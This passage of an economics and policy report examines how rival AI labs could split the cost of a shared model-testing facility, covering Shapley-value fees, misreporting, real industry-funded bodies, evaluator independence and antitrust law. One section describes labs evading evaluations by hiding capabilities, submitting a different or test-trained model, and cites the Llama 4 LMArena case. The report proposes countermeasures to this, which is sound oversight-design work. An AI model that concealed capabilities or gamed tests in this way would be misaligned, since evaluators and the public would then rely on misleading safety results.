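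How well a rule works depends on who uses it. In Chen's sessions with full information, students at the California Institute of Technology played the serial equilibrium 91% of the time, while students at Pasadena City College played it 51% of the time. Labs can hire economists, so they would probably do about as well as the Caltech students or better. The experiments are much less informative about collusion and rivalry, because the students in Gailmard and Palfrey's study sat behind partitions, did not know who was in their group and had no reason to care what the others earned. A handful of AI companies know one another, meet every year and compete for the same customers. The results therefore support the claim that people can learn to bid honestly under such rules, but they barely test whether a few rivals would.

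### False statements about use, tiers and models

A lab can also mislead the facility about how much testing it will need. If members split per-test costs according to forecasts, a lab gains by forecasting too little. Suppose labs A, B and C each forecast tests costing 2, but A runs tests costing 5. If the three labs share the overrun of 3 equally, B and C each pay 1 for A's extra tests. The facility can remove this incentive by billing each lab for the tests it actually runs.

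If the facility must buy computers in advance, it needs labs to forecast their use as well as metering it. A lab can leave everyone short by forecasting too little, or tie up machines that others need by forecasting too much. The facility could charge each lab for the capacity it reserved or the capacity it used, whichever is larger. *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026) avoids misreporting in a pool of consumers by having the operator make all the forecasts. That would be harder at a testing facility, because labs keep their release plans secret.

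The serial formula protects small users when each extra unit of capacity costs more than the last. With Chen's cost function, a user of 4 units pays 32 and a user of 6 units pays 68. If the larger user raises its use to 10 units, the smaller user still pays 32. Under a uniform price, the smaller user's bill would rise from 40 to 56.

Labs can also misreport membership. If a facility costs 12 and has three members, each pays 4. If B and C join through one jointly owned company, the facility sees two members and charges each 6, so B and C pay 3 apiece and A's payment rises from 4 to 6. A lab can sometimes gain by posing as several. Suppose testing is worth 7 to A and 3.5 each to B and C. If all three are honest, B and C refuse to pay 4 and the facility closes. If A registers twice, each membership costs 3, B and C accept, and A pays 6 for something worth 7. A fixed formula can't detect either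 arrangement, so the facility has to check who owns its members and whose models they submit.

The cost rule works well for tiers as long as the lab itself wants the tests. If C says it needs only tiers 1 and 2, its charge falls by the price of tier 3, from 18 to 8, but it loses access to that tier. The other labs' charges don't change. If B says it needs only tier 1, it saves 4 and C's charge rises by 4, but B gives up tests it presumably valued.

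The rule works badly when the tests mainly protect other people. A lab whose model might help someone build a biological weapon may be happy to skip the specialists who would discover this, especially since skipping them lowers its bill. The facility should therefore run a cheap screening test on every submission to decide which tiers the model needs. It could also penalise labs that hide a capability. If hiding one saves C 10 a year and the facility catches one such case in four, the penalty must be more than 40 to deter it.

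Cost sharing is least useful when a lab submits a different model from the one it releases. The lab could send an earlier version, one with extra safeguards, or one trained on the facility's known tests. Testing any of these costs about as much as testing the real product, so the facility can't detect the substitution from the bill. In April 2025, Meta entered Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, using a version it had tuned for conversation instead of the one it released.

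The facility needs access to the deployed model to catch a substitution. It can record a digital fingerprint of the files it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the files the lab runs for customers. It can also buy ordinary access after release and repeat some of the tests. Keeping part of its test library secret prevents labs from training on that part. Fines alone are unlikely to be enough, because releasing a model a few weeks earlier may be worth far more to a lab than its whole share of the facility's cost.

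## Fee rules of real and proposed industry-funded bodies

American brokers, public companies, nuclear operators, chipmakers and drug companies all pay, or once paid, for bodies that inspect them, test their products or do research for them. None uses the Shapley formula. Most charge by size or use, and most are hard to leave.

### How five industries pay

FINRA, the brokerage regulator that Hassabis took as his model, charges mainly by size and activity. A firm pays $1,200 a year on its first $1 million of revenue and a percentage of the rest that varies by bracket. It also pays a fee for each registered employee and, in 2026, about two hundredths of a cent for each share it sells. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to belong, so a firm that leaves would have to give up most of its business. Some firms that traded only for themselves used to stay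 out through an exemption, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) narrowed in 2023.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of public companies, but it charges most of its budget to the companies themselves, in proportion to their market value. The budget was just under $400 million in 2025. Companies worth $75 million or less are exempt. An auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company's fee is overdue, so a company that owes the fee can avoid it only by ceasing to be public.

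US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams visit plants and rate how well the operators run them. Dues depend on how many sites and reactors a member has, which is a reasonable measure of how much work the member creates for INPO. Membership is legally voluntary, but the industry's mutual insurer requires it, and operators need insurance to keep their licences.

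Fourteen chipmakers founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them. Each paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million. Because of these limits, a company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2%, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget.

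LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992 and Harris left in 1993, while the other eleven founders stayed. LSI Logic and Micron had criticised how the consortium spent its money, specifically its shift from manufacturing processes to support for equipment suppliers. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow later estimated that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by about 9%, which suggests that the shared work replaced some duplicate work.

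Drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each application and for each approved product. In fiscal 2026, the fee was $4,682,003 for an application with clinical data, half that for one without, and $442,213 a year for each product. The FDA sets a revenue target and divides it by the number of fees it expects to collect, so each fee rises if it expects to collect fewer. A company that never applies pays nothing but cannot sell a new drug.

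### Who covers the gap when a member leaves

The fee rule may be part of the reason the SEMATECH departures did not set off a collapse like that of the five-lab facility. When Micron left, the other members owed the same fees as before, and the consortium had less money to spend. If no member's fee depends on who else belongs, a departure cannot raise the next member's bill, and members cannot cycle. In terms of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' theorem, a fixed percentage is a Shapley division of the total it collects, not of the cost.

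This stability requires the body to fit its spending to its income. A research consortium can do so by dropping a project, but a testing facility has fixed costs that it cannot cut. If its income falls below those costs, it must raise the rate, find a subsidy or close. A smaller program may also be worth less to the remaining members, so one departure can still lead to others.

The PCAOB and the FDA start from a total and divide it, as in the budget-balanced examples. If membership were voluntary, dividing a fixed bill by market value could cause the same cycle as the revenue-based fee. The PCAOB avoids this problem because its payers cannot easily leave.

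### Tier-by-tier sharing in practice

Economists' standard example of tier-by-tier sharing is the airport, but real airports commonly charge by aircraft weight. Oregon's approach to road costs is closer to the theory. The state regularly studies how much of its highway spending each class of vehicle causes, and legislators use the results when they set fuel and truck taxes.

For bridges, the Oregon study first divides the cost of a structure that could carry only light vehicles among all traffic. It then assigns the cost of each increase in strength to the vehicles heavy enough to need it. Vehicles share each of these costs according to the miles they travel. This is the same as the runway rule if each mile counts as a separate user.

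In the 1970s, Louis Billera, David Heath and Joseph Raanan designed Cornell University's internal rates for long-distance calls using a version of the Shapley value for very large numbers of very small users. In both cases, a single authority knows the costs and can impose the charges. They show that the arithmetic is manageable, but they are weak evidence about competitors who can leave.

### What AI companies pay now

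The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's nearest equivalent, although it publishes guidance and supports research instead of testing its members' models. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. All but about $1,100 of the fiscal 2024 revenue came from membership dues, according to the Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, which Siviq reproduces.

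Neither document lists individual companies' dues. Equal dues of $500,000 would fit both years, because the Forum had four founding members and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The filing also shows exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of June, which could be one member's unpaid dues. If this guess is right, the founders' dues did not fall when membership grew from four to six, and the new members' dues increased the budget instead. The Forum also did not need its dues to match its spending exactly, since it spent only about half of its first year's dues.

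New members of the Frontier Model Forum must promise to support its safety work financially for at least three years, according to its *Membership* page. Members can still leave, but the promise gives the Forum time to adjust.

Separately, the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for a test of whether models can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Rivals therefore paid jointly for a shared test, but the money came from a one-time pool of gifts, so the fund is only weak evidence of whether they would keep paying an annual bill.

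### What they might pay

The AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would be far larger. They based its range on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so at a rate of 0.05% the smallest contributor would pay $9.5 million a year and the largest $50 million. If these two were the only members and the larger one left, the smaller would still owe $9.5 million, but the fund would lose 84% of its income. If the fund instead had to raise the same $59.5 million from whoever remained, the smaller company would owe all of it.

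Capital spending is also an awkward measure of a lab's size. A lab that rents its computers can train a large model while reporting little capital spending, and a company that builds data centers may use much of the space for other customers. The fund would need a rule for how much of a shared data center's cost to count, and each company would have a reason to argue for a low figure.

Reports on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI give no fee rule. Stan describes it as based on FINRA, but it would lack the government oversight and legally required membership that make FINRA's fees easy to collect. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Hassabis's own proposal would have the private sector supply most of the computing infrastructure and technical talent. Contributions in kind would complicate any cost-sharing rule. If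 one lab lends computers and another lends engineers, someone has to price both before the facility can calculate what each lab still owes.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes charging companies that provide computing power instead of billing the labs. These companies would pass the charge on to their customers. Congress would set upper and lower limits for the charge as a percentage of spending on computing. Developers of foreign and open models would contribute whenever their models ran on American computers, so fewer companies could free-ride. The plan would also reduce each developer's influence over the budget. It would need a special rule for companies such as Google, which provides computing power to others and also uses its own to develop frontier models.

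### How close these rules come to the Shapley value

Flat dues equal the Shapley value when every member costs the same to serve. Fees based on a lab's revenue or spending usually differ from the Shapley value, because neither has to match the cost the lab causes. Fees by tier and by test come closest, since they follow the cost function.

| Body or proposal | What the fee depends on | Can a payer leave? | Match with the Shapley value |
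|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Revenue, staff and trades | Only by giving up most brokerage business | Poor, though larger firms do need more oversight |
| PCAOB | Market value | Only by ceasing to be a public company | Poor |
| INPO | Sites and reactors | Yes in law, but the insurer requires membership | Fairly close |
| SEMATECH | Chip sales, within limits | Yes, and three founders did | Poor |
| FDA drug fees | Applications and approved products | Only by not selling new drugs | Fairly close |
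| Frontier Model Forum | Probably flat | Yes, but new members commit for three years | Exact if members cost the same to serve |
| AI Assessment Fund | AI capital spending | Probably, since no law would require membership | Poor |
| Thomas's charge | Spending on computing | Only by avoiding American computers | Poor |

A poor match is not always a reason to reject a rule. Suppose a facility costs $30 million a year, plus $5 million a year for each member's tests. Its large, medium and small members have revenues in the ratio 20 to 8 to 2, and would pay at most $29 million, $14 million and $4 million a year, respectively. The facility could divide the whole bill in proportion to revenue, or it could charge each lab for its own tests and divide only the $30 million that way.

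| Members | Whole bill by revenue | Tests at cost, the rest by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Large and medium | 28.6 and 11.4 | 26.4 and 13.6 |
| All three | 30, 12 and 3 | 25, 13 and 7 |

If revenue determines the whole bill, the small lab joins the other two because it would pay only 3. But it adds 5 to the cost, so the others' bills rise. The large lab then owes 30 and leaves, which raises the medium lab's bill to 32, so it leaves too. The small lab will not pay for a facility alone. Under the two-part fee, the small lab would owe 7, so it stays out and the other two remain. An equal split, which is the Shapley value here, would also leave the facility with no members. With only two members, each would owe 20, more than the medium lab will pay.

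When a facility divides its whole bill in proportion to revenue, a newcomer changes every existing member's charge by the same percentage, and the charges rise if the newcomer pays less than the cost it adds. The two-part fee prevents this because each lab covers its own tests and every newcomer takes over part of the fixed cost. The two-part fee is therefore cross-monotonic, which guarantees an equilibrium at a single facility for any number of labs. The same holds if the facility divides each tier's price among that tier's users in proportion to revenue.

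This result can fail when there are secrecy costs, because a newcomer then adds costs that the other members share. It can also fail when labs can choose between several providers, as in the earlier three-lab cycle. A single facility with modest secrecy costs could still get much of what the Shapley value offers by combining a levy with metered tests. It would also charge more to the labs that can probably afford more.

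### When membership is compulsory

These stability results apply only to labs that can refuse to join. If a law requires every frontier lab to belong, no lab can defect, and the facility can collect its budget under almost any formula. Mandatory membership is why FINRA and the PCAOB can charge by size without worrying about cycles, and it removes most of the need for the Shapley guarantee.

A law that requires testing might still let labs choose among providers or buy extra tiers. The way each provider divides its costs would then affect whether those choices settle. A lab may also be able to change whether the law applies to it. Thomas would include any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level that only a handful of models have reached. A company could train just below that threshold, so he would also let the government designate companies that structure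 themselves to avoid membership. He would have the government control the threshold, because existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves.

Companies can also be pressured to join or stay without being required to. INPO's members could leave, but they would lose their insurance. Thomas suggests that the government could buy AI only from companies that follow the new body's standards, which would make membership more valuable. In the earlier examples, this condition would raise each lab's limit by a different amount, and very little for a lab that sells little to the government.

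When companies are required to fund a body, they take disputes about fees to politicians and the courts because they cannot resign. Congress created a national authority for horse racing in 2020 and required the industry to fund it. The racetrack company Churchill Downs sued in late 2024, objecting to a fee formula that counted prize money as well as the number of horses that ran. The dispute was again about whether to charge by wealth or by use.

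A compulsory body also has great power over its members. The Cato Institute points out that a self-regulator's decision can effectively end a firm's securities business. It adds that lawsuits over the horse racing authority raise similar objections to private bodies that make and enforce rules. For an AI body, it recommends treating rulemaking, auditing and enforcement separately because they raise different constitutional questions. A facility that only ran tests would probably face fewer objections than one that could also block a release.

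### Can labs pay for an independent evaluator?

A facility with a stable membership could still produce results that nobody trusts. The usual objection is that evaluators who depend on the companies they judge have a reason to go easy on them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities also paid for the ratings. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and research that found similar incentives biasing financial audits in management's favour. They add that assessors may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later.

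The December pledges do little to address this objection, because each of the six companies will hire its own auditor. According to Stan, the companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. Such a committee can question the auditor's work, but it is part of the company being audited.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the fund choose and pay the assessors. A lab then could not replace a strict assessor with a lenient one, and an assessor would not lose its income by displeasing one client. Their proposal would also rotate the assessors assigned to each company, set minimum qualifications, and give assessors a protected way to report interference.

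A pooled fund would make assessors less dependent on any one lab, but they would still depend on the labs as a group. How much this matters depends partly on how easily a lab can leave. If the largest contributor provides 84% of the money, as in the two-company example, it can influence the result by threatening to leave, even if it doesn't choose the assessor. Under a fixed levy, the fund would lose that money, so its managers would be tempted to keep the lab happy. Under the Shapley value, the remaining labs would face higher bills, so they too would have a reason to ask the assessors to compromise.

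Before Congress created the PCAOB, the accounting profession paid for its own Public Oversight Board. In 2000, the SEC wanted the board to review whether firms were independent of their clients, but the profession's trade association refused to fund the reviews. Although the board had outside members and a respectable mandate, it could not make the profession pay for the reviews.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, includes protected funding among its conditions. The letter calls for mechanisms that let evaluators expect continued funding after unflattering findings, and it rules out payment that depends on the result. The FDA meets the second requirement fairly well, since a company owes its application fee on submission, whether or not the agency approves the drug.

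According to the letter, AI companies should also neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside. A facility whose members chose its board would fail that standard, however it divided its costs. The Frontier Model Forum has this structure, with each voting member appointing one director. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas recommends a similar independent majority. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, warning that public members' conflicts of interest can shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

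They would instead use money from outside the industry to pay for the specifications that define what counts as safe and tested. Labs would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, and institutions with a record of public service, such as RAND, would carry out the evaluations. The labs would also make multiyear commitments that tie funding to model access, so that no lab could quietly withdraw either.

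This plan suits cost sharing well because a tier-by-tier formula can divide the cost of equipment that several labs use, whereas the cost of writing standards has no natural division by user. But equipment and standards are hard to keep separate. A facility can run only the tests its equipment allows, so labs that pay for a cyber range but not for a biology laboratory influence what evaluators can find. An independent body would therefore have to decide what to build, and the labs would decide only how to divide the cost.

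Money from outside the industry may still have ties to it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund, and the evaluators those charities support. He also finds staff who have moved among all of these. His essay does not show that such links changed any evaluation, and he is more concerned with whether the public can reasonably trust the results. His case on that point is strong, since giving through a charity does not remove a donor's stake in AI companies. It is less clear who would pay instead, since Congress has given even CAISI little money.

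An industry-funded body can also lose its independent manager. The nonprofit Meridian Institute first ran the AI Safety Fund, but in June 2025 the institute announced that it would close, and the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, took over. This may matter little for research grants, but a fund that paid for evaluations of its contributors' models would need a plan for replacing its manager with another independent one.

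### What rivals may agree on

Competition law limits what members can do together even if they divide the costs fairly. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A 1984 law, which Congress later widened to cover joint production and standards organisations, somewhat reduces the legal risk of cooperating by requiring courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and testing against the harm to competition. Companies that notify the government of their venture are also liable only for actual damages in a private lawsuit, instead of three times that amount. The law does not protect exchanges of information about prices, sales or marketing unless the project reasonably needs them.

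In December 2024, the US competition agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. That left companies more dependent on statutes, court decisions and Justice Department reviews of specific plans. Thomas thinks a full AI self-regulator would need an antitrust exemption from Congress. In the meantime, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that shields its members from antitrust liability.

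The American Gas Association ran a laboratory that tested gas appliances and gave approved models a seal. The manufacturer Radiant Burners alleged that the laboratory had rejected its heater without using objective standards, partly because competitors influenced the tests, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. In 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the Sherman Act. An AI facility would run the same antitrust risk if its members' staff helped fail a rival's model, or if members agreed not to do business with labs that lacked a certificate.

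The European Union's rules lead to similar advice. Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally acceptable if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, adoption is voluntary, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. An arrangement that does not meet these conditions is not automatically illegal, but its members must examine its effects on competition. The Standards Authority could have difficulty meeting the first condition if its three founders wrote the standards alone and later applied them to Meta.

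Agreements between labs on how safe to be can also break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. It did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank. By analogy, labs could probably agree on a common test and share its cost. An agreement not to test more thoroughly than the standard required would be much riskier, as would a private agreement to delay releases.

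In March 2025, the rival companies in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A shared facility could similarly tell labs about a new way around a safeguard, preferably without naming the lab whose model it was found in. Release dates, prices and customer lists should stay with the facility's own staff, and labs should not see one another's unpublished results unless safety requires it.

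A lab can learn confidential information about its rivals from its own bill. At the three-tier facility, Lab B pays 20 alone, 14 with A, 10 with C and 8 with both, so it can tell from its bill who else has joined. Membership will usually be public, but the use of a particular tier may not be. If a lab has been paying 10 for a biology tier and its bill falls to 5, it knows that a rival has started to use the tier, perhaps because that rival is about to release a stronger model. The facility could hide the timing by charging fixed amounts during the year and settling the difference later, with an outside accountant checking the calculation. The labs would then lose some of the openness that makes tier-by-tier charges easy to verify.
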